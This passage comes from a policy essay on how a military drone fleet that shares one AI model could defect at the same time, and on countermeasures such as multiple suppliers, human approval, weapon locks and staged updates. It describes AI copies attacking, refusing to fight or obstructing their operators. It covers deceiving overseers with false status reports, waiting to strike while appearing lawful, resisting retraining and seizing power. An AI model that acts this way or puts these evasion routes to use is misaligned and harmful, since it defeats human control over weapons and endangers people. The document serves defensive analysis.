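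These were also very small armies. Gabon's had about 600 men, and Dahomey's had about 800 a few years before its coup, so 60 soldiers were roughly 8 per cent of the force. The cases support the claim that a small share of an army can win if the rest stays out. They provide little evidence about whether it could hold a large country, or about what happens when outsiders intervene. In Brazzaville in 1966, rebel paratroopers occupied part of the city and cut its telephone and transport links, but the coup failed because more than 200 Cuban soldiers protected the government and its radio station.

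Forethought lists several reasons why other forces may stay out of a coup, including fear of bloodshed, intimidation, popular support for it, and confusion that lasts until it is too late. A fleet acting on its own behalf could cause confusion and fear, but it would probably lack popular support. In Singh's account, officers join the likely winner to avoid a bloodbath within their own army. A general attacked by drones with no human leader would lack that motive because he could fight back without shooting at fellow soldiers, so the copies would do better with a human figurehead.

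### Attack, refusal and obstruction

A fleet that defected all at once could attack, refuse to fight, or obstruct the people who try to respond. An attack does the most damage in the first hour, when aircraft are parked in the open and commanders are at their desks. It also uses up ammunition and makes it clear to everyone who the enemy is.

Refusing to fight is much easier than attacking. The drones simply stay on the ground when an invasion begins or when plotters march on the capital. They need no ammunition and don't have to divide up targets. Every copy does the same thing, which is the kind of coordination that copies managed best in experiments. The army may also mistake refusal for a software fault and try to repair the drones instead of scrapping them. A copy therefore loses less if a refusal fails than if an attack fails, so it can refuse with less confidence that the others will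 join.

Obstruction depends on position more than on firepower. Uncrewed boats could block a harbour mouth, and trucks could stop on a runway. An orchestrator could report that all is well, list loyal vehicles as out of service, or send repair crews to the wrong base. Forethought's scenario of a coup by hacking relies partly on obstruction, since the plotter disables some military systems and uses others to impose martial law. Forethought adds that a head of state whose control of military AI is too limited for a takeover might still be able to stop those systems from opposing him.

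Inaction alone can decide a contest between human factions. In *46*, the AXRP episode on AI-enabled coups (Filan, 2025), Davidson said that a plotter would not need most of a military's AI systems to be loyal to him. If 10 per cent were, and the other 90 per cent defaulted to inaction in a constitutional crisis, the 10 per cent could present everyone with a finished coup. This is awkward for developers, because a safeguard that looks sensible, having armed drones stand down when orders conflict, would prevent the drones from stopping a coup as well as from joining one.

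A simple model of combat shows how refusal could decide a war between states. In the engineer Frederick Lanchester's *square law*, each side loses units at a rate proportional to the number of enemy units still fighting. If the two sides have A and B units of equal quality, A² − B² stays constant, so the larger side wins with √(A² − B²) units left. A country with 100 units would beat a rival with 80 and have 60 left. The table shows what happens if the larger country's automated units either refuse to fight the rival or attack the rest of their own army.

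| Automated share of the force | The automated part refuses to fight a rival with 80 units | The automated part attacks the loyal part |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | Country wins with 41 units left | Loyal part wins with 89 left |
| 25% | Rival wins with 28 left | Loyal part wins with 71 left |
| 90% | Rival wins with 79 left | Automated part wins with 89 left |

The middle row matters most because a fleet that makes up a quarter of the force would lose a fight with its own army but could still make its country lose the war by doing nothing. The effect depends on how evenly matched the two states are. Against a rival with 40 units, more than 60 per cent of the force would have to refuse to fight before the result changed. The law leaves out surprise, terrain and supply, and real battles seldom follow it closely.

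If the copies refuse, somebody else wins. Refusal therefore serves a misaligned goal only if the winner would suit that goal better than the current owner. A faction that had promised to cancel the fleet's retraining might be such a winner.

### Fuel, missiles and launch crews

Surprise could make an attack more effective than the table suggests, but only briefly. A one-way attack drone, the type that American forces fired at Iran, destroys itself on its first mission. If a fleet had 1,000 of them, with 200 fuelled and armed on launchers and 800 in crates, and 60 per cent of the 200 got through, they would hit 120 targets. That could be enough to kill a government's leaders or cripple several air bases. The other 800 would stay in their crates until people unpacked and launched them, and survivors of the first attack would be unlikely to do that.

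Reusable drones last longer but need constant service. If holding a capital took 20 armed drones overhead at all times, and each could fly for ten hours, the fleet would have to make 48 flights a day. People today refuel, rearm and launch such aircraft. Without ground crews, a reserve of 200 ready-to-fly drones would last about four days, and less if they had to fire their missiles. The drones might threaten the crews into working, but mechanics could still work slowly or badly, and a drone circling at 3,000 metres could not easily check their repairs.

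How much jamming would help depends on where the AI runs. If one orchestrator has turned and the drones follow its commands, cutting the radio link stops the attack, or at least stops new orders. If every drone carries its own copy, each can continue with what it has already decided. The drones over Zaporizhzhia, for example, had no radio link to cut. Where drones with their own copies do share a link, jamming would still prevent them from telling one another which targets they had hit, and many would be wasted on targets already destroyed.

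The fleet would also face everything that doesn't run its model, such as crewed units and other companies' drones. Davidson told Filan that an automated military would have hundreds of different AI systems controlling hundreds of kinds of equipment. He was describing an AI company that wanted to take over the military through systems its own AI had helped design, and he thought making them all controllable might be too hard. A takeover would be even harder for a fleet whose model had acquired its goal by accident, because nobody would have planned for the other systems to cooperate with it.

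Holding power is harder than taking it, because a government needs people to run the power stations, pay the police and bring in food. Drones can kill people who refuse to do these jobs but can't replace them. Davidson mentions a military government in Ghana that handed power back to a more democratic regime because dissatisfaction was so widespread.

### A force that is 10 per cent automated, and one that is 90 per cent

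In a force that is 10 per cent automated, defection would be a disaster but would almost certainly not lead to a takeover. Just to make the numbers equal, the automated tenth would have to knock out eight-ninths of the loyal force before the loyal side could respond. The loyal side would also control the fuel, the spare parts and the factories. The American military of late 2026, with its thousand or so new one-way attack drones in the Middle East, is much closer to this case than to the other.

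At 90 per cent the balance reverses, but only if the percentage includes support work, because a fleet is limited by its least automated essential job. An army could replace nine-tenths of its pilots and gunners with AI and still rely on people to drive its fuel trucks and load its missiles. Such a fleet would win the first battle in the table but run out of fuel and loaded missiles within days.

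Factories matter for the same reason over a longer period. A fleet of 1,000 drones that loses 5 per cent of its remaining drones each day shrinks by about half in two weeks and to about 46 drones in 60 days. With a factory that delivers 30 new drones a day, it levels off at 600 and can fight indefinitely. But even a factory with an automated assembly line needs chips, explosives, metal and electricity. If it depends on people for these, they can still limit production, and some supplies may come from countries that have cut off trade.

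Forethought expects AI to remove much of this dependence eventually. It cites a rough estimate that a humanoid robot costs $18 an hour to operate, which might fall below $1 as production grows, and argues that a new ruler could then defeat strikes by replacing the strikers with robots. It acknowledges that building robots that match people at every physical task would take significant technical progress. Until then, workers can still limit what any regime does by refusing to cooperate, whether a person or an AI is in charge.

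The coup cases are limited evidence of what a fleet could hold without a human leader. Forethought is right that partial automation may be enough for a coup, because a human plotter can rely on soldiers who stay neutral at first and clerks who keep working. A fleet with no human leader could rely on these people much less, so it would need far more automation to keep what it seized.

### Hundreds of millions of copies

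The best-known argument that AI could overpower people by outnumbering them comes from Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell. He assumes that around 2036 a developer produces the first AI that can do roughly any job a person can do remotely from a computer. Because training such a system takes far more computing power than running it, the developer could use the computers that trained it to run several hundred million copies for about a year each. That would be more than 100 times the size of the American armed forces, including reserves, and 5 to 10 per cent of the world's working-age population. The copies could then earn money to rent more computers and find ways to run more copies on each one.

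Forethought's figures are similar or larger. It thinks AI companies could probably run millions or billions of copies by 2030 if each copy used computing power as efficiently as a human brain.

Both estimates count workers, most of whom would have no weapons. The number of vehicles that carry missiles limits how many copies can fire one. Karnofsky also assumes that the AI systems want to overthrow humanity and will coordinate to do it, so his numbers help estimate whether they would win, but not whether they would try.

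Unlike drones, his AI copies run in data centres, and he accepts that if the threat became obvious, people could attack or shut down the few places that hold most of the servers. He argues that the systems would first acquire a safe headquarters. They might use threats or promises to get people to rent servers for them, deceive a company about what its own servers were doing, or make a deal with a government. If they already operated enough drones and other military equipment, they could defend some territory.

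A weapon fleet would have a smaller task in this scenario than in a coup. It would need to protect one data centre and inflict heavy losses on any attackers while the copies inside did the planning, research and recruiting. The limits on fuel and ground crews would still apply, and a saboteur could cut the data centre's power lines many kilometres away. But if a government hesitated for a month, as governments do when the facts are unclear, the copies might have time to move elsewhere.

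Karnofsky considers the objection that no single group of AI systems could win because many companies and governments will have AI. He answers that a balance of power doesn't help if AI systems in general have goals at odds with people's and are willing to work together, because then their total strength matters. This assumes much more than one flawed model in one fleet. The attack on Hugging Face provides no evidence for the assumption, since it involved only OpenAI's models.

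### Winning without weapons, or waiting for them

A sufficiently capable AI might not need a weapon fleet. Karnofsky summarises an older argument, associated with Nick Bostrom, in which a system far more intelligent than people hacks computers around the world, manipulates human psychology, makes a fortune and designs weapons that overpower every army. Davidson described to Filan how a person might use such a system to set up automated factories under cover of a military research project and quickly build drones, or stranger weapons, that the official military never adopts. This *secret build-out* is the only one of Forethought's four ways to stage a coup with military AI that doesn't require the state to have deployed military AI first.

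If this argument is right, limits on today's drones offer little protection against the most capable future systems, and a country's safety depends as much on its computers and laboratories as on its weapons. But the argument requires abilities far beyond any that current models have shown, and Davidson says it relies on the more science-fictional claims about superintelligence. Claims about the danger of shared weapon software need not depend on it, because a model of ordinary ability that already controls the weapons would have less to invent.

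The other reply is that a capable AI could wait. A model that would lose at 10 per cent automation has a reason to serve faithfully until automation reaches 90 per cent. In Karnofsky's main scenario, people give AI most of the access it would need by putting it into companies, robots and military equipment because it is useful. He compares the result to a civil war in which a rebellious population avoids isolated, hopeless attacks until it sees a chance to win together. On this view, the physical limits of 2026 would delay an attack but not rule it out.

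But a model that waits risks being replaced or discovered before it attacks. Suppose an attack has a 5 per cent chance of success today, 60 per cent in five years and 90 per cent in ten, and that each year there is a 30 per cent chance that the army replaces the model or discovers its goal. The model has a 17 per cent chance of surviving five years, so a plan to attack then succeeds about 10 per cent of the time, which is better than attacking at once. A plan to wait ten years succeeds only 2.5 per cent of the time. Frequent replacement can therefore make waiting a losing strategy, but it also gives a model less to lose by attacking early.

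A misaligned goal could outlast the model that holds it. Forethought describes how a company's AI workforce, once secretly loyal to its chief executive, could build the same loyalty into each new generation it helped design. A model with a misaligned goal of its own might try the same thing. Replacing the model would then work only if its successor did not inherit the goal, and an army that changed its software every year could keep acquiring models that had it.

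### How a human coup could open the way

A human plotter could supply much of what a misaligned fleet lacks, including a familiar person to speak on the radio, officers who stay neutral because they think they know who is winning, and orders that put more weapons under AI control. Forethought warns that the plotter might then rule only until the AI seized power for itself. Davidson told Filan that a president who knew his AI was misaligned would be unwise to give it a robot army, so the danger comes from misaligned systems that seem trustworthy.

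The coup would also remove safeguards that had protected the president himself. Most people oppose him, so he can't easily appoint them to supervise the AI. He has dismissed the officers who might have disobeyed, and he has reason to automate the fuel depots and factories where workers could strike, though both steps make him more dependent on the model.

Filan suggested that this prospect might deter plotters. Someone who succeeds in building a secretly loyal AI has learned that an AI can hide its loyalties, and should wonder whether it is hiding others. Even a 1 in 20 chance of causing an AI takeover seems a bad gamble for an executive who already has a comfortable life. Davidson was not convinced, because the company might have better tests than outsiders, and if it was already willing to sell the model widely despite some risk, adding a secret loyalty need not worry it much more. But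 he accepted that a plotter would have to push AI into the military faster than rivals did, and that a real fear of misalignment would discourage this.

A successful coup is weaker evidence that the AI is aligned than it might seem, even though the AI could have taken power for itself and instead gave it to the new ruler. Suppose he thought beforehand that there was a 20 per cent chance the AI was misaligned, and a 50 per cent chance that a misaligned AI would still serve him through the first year. After a loyal year, he should lower his estimate of the chance of misalignment to about 11 per cent. But if a misaligned AI would always find it useful to keep him as a front while foreign armies were still a threat and people still ran the factories, the loyal year should not change his estimate at all.

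## Measures that make simultaneous action less likely

An army can reduce the risk of simultaneous defection without knowing whether its model has a misaligned goal. It can change which weapons share software, what they can do without a person's consent, and what force is ready to stop them. All of these measures have military disadvantages, and some make a different failure more likely.

### Buying from several suppliers

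Using several AI suppliers makes condition 1, the shared model, less likely to hold. Forethought advises governments to buy AI for critical systems from several independent providers, and wants military AI to be developed with systems from more than one AI company. Forethought is concerned about secret loyalties, which a sole provider could spread to every weapon, but the same reasoning applies to a misaligned goal that arose unintentionally. Forethought also notes that comparable systems from different companies could monitor one another.

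Using several suppliers protects a fleet only to the extent that their systems fail independently, and developing the systems separately doesn't guarantee that. John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested this in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (1986). Students at two American universities separately wrote 27 programs from one specification, for a simplified anti-missile system that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. Knight and Leveson then ran every program on the same million inputs. Six programs never failed, and the worst failed on less than 1 per cent of inputs. If the failures had been independent, two or more programs would have failed together on about 126 inputs. They failed together on 1,255, including two inputs on which eight programs failed.

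Some of the students had made the same mistake, but programs with different mistakes could also fail together, because some of those mistakes were triggered by the same difficult inputs.

Diversity still helped a great deal. On average, a single program failed on about 700 inputs in a million. Knight and Leveson's counts imply that at least two of three randomly chosen programs would fail together on about 37 inputs in a million, so using the majority answer would cut the failure rate by a factor of about 19. If the programs had failed independently, the rate would have been about one in a million.

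Language models also make many of the same errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg, Peng and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, compared with about a third if they had chosen randomly among the wrong answers. Models from the same company or with the same architecture had more errors in common. But the larger and more accurate models, which an army would presumably prefer, had highly correlated errors even when their makers and designs differed.

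If two models give the same wrong answer in an exam, that is only indirect evidence that they share a goal. Nobody has measured how often two companies' models acquire the same unwanted goal. Some overlap is plausible because the models have similar training text and similar scoring, and two suppliers may also have fine-tuned the same base model.

Suppose that the army splits its 1,000 drones equally between two suppliers, and that each supplier's model has a 1 per cent chance of having a goal that would turn all its copies against the army. In the last row of the table, if one model has such a goal, there is a 30 per cent chance that the other does too. Both percentages are invented.

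| Arrangement | Chance that at least half the fleet can turn | Chance that the whole fleet can turn |
|---|---|---|
| One supplier | 1% | 1% |
| Two suppliers, independent flaws | 1.99% | 0.01% |
| Two suppliers, overlapping flaws | 1.7% | 0.3% |

Adding a second supplier makes the whole fleet much less likely to defect but almost doubles the chance that part of it will. The expected number of drones with a flawed model is ten in every row. The army therefore benefits only if half a fleet would do much less than half the harm of a whole one, because the second supplier protects only against the worst case.

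With two suppliers, it is doubtful that the loyal drones could defeat the flawed ones, because the two halves would be the same size and the flawed half would have surprise on its side. With five equal suppliers, the flawed fifth would have to destroy three-quarters of the other drones before they responded to make the numbers equal. But the chance that at least one fifth of the fleet can turn would be 4.9 per cent if flaws are independent. A fifth that merely refused to fight could also be enough to lose a war. In the earlier example of a country with 100 units and a rival with 80, it would erase the country's advantage.

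An army could also require both models to approve every weapon release, instead of splitting the fleet between them. Knight and Leveson's results bear most directly on this arrangement, because both models judge the same situation. With overlapping flaws, the chance that both models are flawed, and so could approve an attack on the army's own bases, is 0.3 per cent. However, either model could ground the whole fleet by withholding approval, and the chance that at least one is flawed is 1.7 per cent. Two models that can exchange messages might also cooperate, as OpenAI's two did in the attack on Hugging Face.

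Diversity also has more ordinary drawbacks. The army has to train mechanics and operators on several systems, and drones from different suppliers may cooperate badly when a battle depends on it. Running different AI systems on the drones also doesn't help if a single orchestrator assigns all their tasks.

American policy currently encourages both variety in AI models and reuse of software. In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), President Trump criticises "dangerous dependencies on single vendors" and orders the Pentagon to change its buying procedures so that it can quickly bring in advanced models from several companies. Yet new Pentagon software rules, which took effect on 8 September, make reuse across the department the default, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*. Reuse saves money and spreads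 well-tested code, but it also spreads any flaws the tests missed. The same rules require teams to record which models and versions they used to generate or test software. These records could at least reveal when two apparently separate products relied on the same model.

### A person's approval for each attack

Requiring a person to approve each target before a drone can fire addresses condition 6, because it leaves a misaligned copy with very little force it can use on its own. It also makes a simultaneous strike harder, because every attack needs a separate approval and the first few strange requests should alert somebody.

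If a fleet finds 300 targets in ten minutes and a careful check takes one minute, the army would need 30 people to do nothing but check targets. A single operator would have two seconds per target. The Pentagon's orchestrator contest has the opposite goal of having one person direct as many vehicles as possible.

Jamming makes it harder to require human approval for each shot. If an enemy blocks the radio link during 40 per cent of the moments when a drone has a target in view, a fleet that requires approval loses 40 per cent of its shots. The drone's own transmissions may also help the enemy find it. The drones over Zaporizhzhia had no antennas, so they were immune to this kind of jamming, but no one could approve their shots after launch.

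Speed has the same effect where there is no jamming. A ship's crew may have seconds to respond to an incoming missile, so armed forces accepted automatic fire for that kind of defence decades ago. It is hard to keep that exception from growing. US targeting doctrine, revised in April 2026, says that the speed of future warfare and adversaries' progress in AI may require "completely autonomous systems", according to Bloomberg News' *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. It envisages a shift from humans starting each action to AI starting it while a human monitors. The doctrine acknowledges serious moral and legal dilemmas and calls for clear ethical guidelines, but does not supply them. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously.

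Both statements can be true, since one describes present practice and the other a possible future. But an army that expects its enemy to stop requiring human approval has a strong reason to do the same, even if both armies would be safer keeping the requirement.

Approval can fail even when the link works and there is plenty of time. The operator usually sees only what the software displays, and if the orchestrator labels a friendly depot as an enemy one, even a conscientious operator may approve the attack. Someone who has approved 5,000 correct requests in a row is also unlikely to examine the next one as closely as the first. To be useful, the check needs information that the model cannot alter, such as a separately maintained map of friendly positions. It also needs a few deliberately false requests to test whether operators are paying attention.

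Commanders often prefer to approve a whole mission rather than each attack. They set an area, a period and a type of target, and the drone selects targets within those limits. This approach still works when communications are jammed, but it restrains a misaligned drone only if something other than the drone's own model enforces the limits.

### Locks the model cannot open

The precedent is the *permissive action link*, a coded lock built into a nuclear weapon that prevents anyone from arming it without the right code. President Kennedy ordered such locks in June 1962 for American nuclear weapons assigned to NATO forces in Europe, where some were mounted on allied aircraft with only a small American guard. Later types disabled the weapon after several wrong codes. The lock protects against unauthorized use without anyone having to judge the loyalty of the pilot or the host country.

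The equivalent on a drone would be a small circuit between the main computer and the fuse or missile rail. It would run a few lines of ordinary code, with no trained model, and let a firing signal through only with an authorisation code that an outside authority had issued for a certain area and certain hours. Like human approval, it targets condition 6. Forethought proposes related limits to stop rulers from using autonomous weapons against domestic opponents, including *geofencing*, which confines a weapon to a permitted area, and a requirement that several people authorise its use. These limits would also restrain a misaligned fleet.

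If only 100 of 1,000 drones are unlocked at any time, no more than 100 can fire together, whatever the other 900 are disposed to do. This limit protects least during a war, when an army would unlock nearly all its drones, and war is also one of the most likely triggers for defection.

Geofences and warhead locks both have weak points. A geofence works only if the drone knows where it is, and an enemy can mislead the drone by broadcasting false satellite-navigation signals. Friendly units may also move inside the fence after it is drawn. A drone with a locked warhead can still fly into something, though it does much less damage than if the warhead detonated. And an orchestrator that has turned against its operators might obtain valid codes by giving a plausible reason for needing them, unless the people who issue the codes have their own information about the battle.

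The history of nuclear locks suggests that the harder part is getting armed forces to use them. Bruce Blair, a former American missile launch officer, said that Strategic Air Command had set the launch codes for its Minuteman missiles to eight zeros so that nothing would delay a launch. The US Air Force has denied this. The Royal Navy resisted similar controls in the 1960s, arguing that it would be invidious to suggest that senior officers might defy their orders. The Royal Air Force protected some of its nuclear bombs with little more than a cylindrical key until 1998.

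Commanders of drone units would have a better reason to resist code locks than commanders of nuclear forces. Nuclear weapons are few and their owners hope never to use them, while an army may fire thousands of cheap drones in a week. Each drone would need a working code, and a lost code or broken lock would leave a soldier without support. A lock that can be opened once for a whole day's operations in one area would be less of a burden, but it would also give less protection.

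### Updating a few drones at a time

In a *staged update*, the army installs new software on a small group of weapons first, and on the rest only if nothing goes wrong. This makes condition 1 less likely to hold, because the fleet runs several versions while the update spreads. It also makes condition 5 less likely to hold, because the army tests the software in real use on the first group.

In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to its customers' Windows computers without a staged rollout and withdrew it 78 minutes later. Microsoft estimated that the update crashed 8.5 million machines. A first stage of a few thousand computers would have revealed the fault, because they crashed as soon as they processed the update.

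A trial must run longer to detect a flaw that appears less often. Suppose the army installs a new version on 50 drones for four weeks. If the flaw has a 1 per cent chance of appearing in each drone each week, the trial has an 87 per cent chance of revealing it. If the weekly chance is 0.1 per cent, the trial's chance falls to 18 per cent. If the copies will act on the flaw only in a war, a peacetime trial has no chance of revealing it.

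Even then, staging updates may help, because a mix of versions makes each copy less certain that the others will join it. This works only if the versions differ in ways that affect whether they would join. If the misaligned goal came from the base model and the update only improved navigation, the old and new drones would still share that goal.

Staging updates leaves most of the fleet with known faults for longer. In a war where the enemy changes its jamming every few weeks, a four-week delay could make an update useless by the time it arrives. The Pentagon's new software rules favour speed. According to ExecutiveGov's *DOW CIO Issues Accelerated Mission Software Policy*, they direct departments to run automated systems that continuously integrate and deliver software, with testing connected to the same process. Updates can still be staged under these rules, since an automated system can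 send an update to 50 drones as easily as to 5,000, but someone has to choose the smaller number and keep to it during a war. The rules do require a human to review and approve any AI-generated change to functions critical for safety or security, which closes one route by which a model with a misaligned goal might tamper with its successors.

### Crewed forces strong enough to win

The remaining way to undermine condition 6 is to keep enough crewed units to defeat the automated ones. This would be useful even if the crewed units never fought, because a copy that could foresee defeat would have less reason to act.

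The share of the force that must be crewed depends on how much of the crewed force is lost before it responds. If all units are equally capable and a surprise attack destroys a third of the crewed ones, crewed units must make up 60 per cent of the whole force to match the drones afterwards. If the attack destroys half, they must make up two-thirds. Dispersing aircraft, keeping some crews on alert, and holding the drones' fuel and missiles in depots that people control would all reduce the required share.

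Keeping crewed units alongside automated ones is probably the most reliable of these measures, because it doesn't depend on understanding the model. But it gives up most of the benefits of automation. Soldiers cost more to train and replace than drones, and they can be killed. An army that matched every automated unit with a crewed one would be paying for two armies, and a rival that didn't do this could buy more drones with the same money.

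Weapons designed to shoot down drones are a cheaper reserve, and in 2026 the Pentagon sent far more of them than attack drones to the Middle East. But operators normally set these weapons not to fire on friendly aircraft, and a fleet that turned on its operators would still appear friendly. Operators would need a quick way to reclassify their own drones as hostile, which enemy hackers would have a strong incentive to exploit.

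A crewed force can also be less independent of the AI than it looks, because its pilots may depend on the same AI for warnings and target lists, or on automated trucks for fuel. A human force strong enough to defeat every machine is also well placed to stage a coup of its own.

### Off-switches and who holds them

Outside companies will have little power to stop an American fleet. NSPM-11 requires agencies to ensure, through contracts or other means, that no company can disable, degrade or block an AI system that American forces depend on, or materially modify one without the government's knowledge and approval. This is sensible because a supplier with a secret off-switch could use it to extort the military, and a hacker who found the switch could disable the country's AI-dependent weapons.

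The rule also removes a check, because a company that discovers a misaligned goal in a model it has already sold cannot shut down the drones or quietly replace the weights. It has to persuade the government to act. The White House does require controllability, which the memorandum defines as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action, so the government can hold a shutdown switch itself, though the switch may not work on a drone with a jammed or missing antenna.

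### Directive 3000.09 and the January memo

American rules on autonomous weapons do not require a person to approve each attack. The January 2023 version of the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* requires that commanders and operators be able to apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" whenever force is used. "Appropriate" leaves room for a weapon that chooses its own targets after launch. The directive also requires rigorous testing of hardware and software, but it sets no limit on how many weapons may run the same model.

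The Directive does not apply to unarmed platforms, cyber capabilities or autonomous systems that are not weapon systems. It may or may not apply to an orchestrator, a program that has no weapons of its own but assigns targets to a thousand drones, depending on whether lawyers treat it as part of the weapons it commands. Forethought says that general-purpose AI systems in the military are not specifically regulated, though they might one day command entire battalions. In *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, Tan (2026) argues that a more basic problem is that nobody can agree on what "autonomous weapons" means.

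How far the Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 weakened the Directive is disputed. The Department of War (2026) issued the strategy on 9 January as a memo to senior leaders. Forecast International's *The U.S. DoD’s AI Acceleration Strategy* (2026) lists finding and removing bureaucratic obstacles to the use of AI models among its aims. The department also planned a team with authority to waive requirements that are not set in statute. On one reading, officials could now waive the Directive's reviews, because the Directive is department policy and not statute. On the other, a general instruction to cut red tape leaves a specific weapons policy in force until somebody changes it.

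The June memorandum suggests that Directive 3000.09 is still legally in force. It gave the defence secretary 90 days to update the Directive and ordered a review every year, which would make little sense if the Directive had already lapsed. But the 90 days ran out in September, so the 2023 wording is at best provisional. The update must also fit a policy of removing unnecessary barriers to adoption.

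Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) asked the Pentagon how it was balancing rapid adoption against the danger that foreign adversaries would manipulate weapons to cause friendly fire. A Senate panel has approved rules on AI and autonomous weapons (Arms Control Association, *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, 2026). A statute would be harder to undo than the Directive, which Forethought notes could be rescinded at any time.

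### Britain and the talks in Geneva

The British debate centres on whether a person must select each target. In *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* (2022), the Ministry of Defence ruled out weapons that identify, select and attack targets without "context-appropriate human involvement". The ministry did not think this required a person to be involved in every shot, and gave the example of a ship under attack from hypersonic missiles, whose defences might have to fire faster than anyone could react. In *Proceed with Caution* (2023), a House of Lords committee recommended that the government ensure human control at every stage of an autonomous weapon's life and adopt a definition of such weapons. The government declined to adopt a definition.

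The committee's position would do more to prevent simultaneous defection, but the ministry's is easier to maintain during a war. A person can satisfy the ministry's formula by setting limits before launch, but a misaligned copy would still be free to choose within those limits.

The same ambiguity appears in international talks. Members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts weapons such as blinding lasers, have discussed autonomous weapons for more than ten years. ThePrint reported that a draft text discussed in Geneva in March 2026 proposed "context appropriate human judgment and control". The treaty's expert group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September, according to a United Nations transcript, and passed the matter to the November review conference.

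That conference ended on 21 November with an agreement to spend two years developing an instrument, but states left open whether it would be legally binding. Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reports that the mandate uses the word "develop" because some delegations objected to "negotiate". It also reports that most countries supported binding rules and that the United States and Russia opposed them. *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate ‘killer robots’ by 2028* (Farge, 2026) attributes the weak outcome to Russia's opposition.

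Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the agreement a "significant achievement" and said that the path to a binding instrument was still open. The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted a missed opportunity. It noted that 163 states had backed a call for negotiations in a UN General Assembly committee the month before, according to News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). The Red Cross wants to ban weapons that target people directly and autonomous weapons whose effects are unpredictable. The second ban would directly address misaligned goals if states accepted that a trained model with untested dispositions is unpredictable, but armies that rely on such models would have strong reason to argue that theirs are predictable.

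### The case for uniform software

Most of the measures above make a fleet less uniform, and uniformity has benefits. If a drone in a uniform fleet mistakes ambulances for troop carriers, engineers can correct the model once and send the correction to every unit. With five suppliers, five teams must check whether their models make the same mistake, and some will be slow.

An army can also test one model more thoroughly than several with the same number of trials. The earlier rule gave a bound of 0.03 per cent for 10,000 clean trials of one model. If the army divides those trials equally among five models, the bound for each rises to 0.15 per cent. If using several suppliers leaves each model poorly tested, diversity could raise the chance of a flaw while limiting how much of the fleet it affects. A small army with few engineers may be safer with one model that it examines thoroughly and a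 crewed force that can stop it.

The strongest argument for uniformity concerns unlawful orders. Suppose a president orders 1,000 soldiers to fire on a parliament and each has a 30 per cent chance of refusing. About 700 will still fire. If the president instead gives the order to 1,000 drones whose shared model reliably refuses such orders, none will fire, and a plotter cannot seek out more willing drones because they all run the same model.

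If the fleet uses several models, someone planning a coup can try each of them. If each of five suppliers' models has an independent 90 per cent chance of refusing, the chance that at least one obeys is 41 per cent. One obedient model would give the plotter only a fifth of the fleet, but Davidson's example of a successful coup needed just a tenth of the army.

*Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe et al., 2025) develops the idea of dependable refusal by proposing that AI agents be designed to obey a broad set of laws even when the people they work for instruct them otherwise, at least in high-stakes government roles. It contrasts such agents with "AI henchmen", which are loyal to their principals and willing to break the law for them. The proposal is aimed mainly at human abuse of power, but it would also give a fleet's AI copies a reason not to attack their own bases, if training instils the rule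 as intended. A model that had only learned to appear lawful during tests would behave like a law-following one until it saw a chance to defect, so the weapons would still need a lock.

Forethought supports the proposal but lists open questions, such as which laws an AI should follow and how it should decide whether an action would probably break one. These questions are hard in peacetime and harder in a constitutional crisis, when two people may each claim to be the lawful president and cite different courts. A narrower rule, that AI must not help to undermine the constitutional order, avoids many everyday disputes but doesn't settle which claimant is the lawful president.

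Refusal by an entire force is itself dangerous. If a shared model misreads the law, every copy will make the same mistake, and a country's drones could all refuse to fire during an invasion. An enemy could try to cause this, for instance by painting hospital markings on its ammunition depots or by sending the drones a forged court order. Soldiers would make such mistakes too, but they would not all make them at the same time.

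An army can limit the damage from a simultaneous refusal by passing the refused orders to crewed units, whose crews decide whether to carry them out. This keeps most of the protection against a coup, because a plotter still has to persuade people. It works only while there are enough crewed units to carry out the orders.

Investigators would also have to find out why the drones refused, since a model protecting the constitution and a model protecting itself might give the same explanation. Forethought suggests keeping comprehensive logs of government AI use and automatically reporting suspicious behaviour to an oversight body, such as a court or a congressional committee. Investigators could use these logs to replay the refused order to a copy of the model, changing one fact at a time. If the model was following the law, it should change its answer when a valid court ruling makes the order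 lawful. If it changes its answer only when the order no longer threatens to take the drones out of service, it was probably protecting itself, which is a more serious problem than misreading the law.
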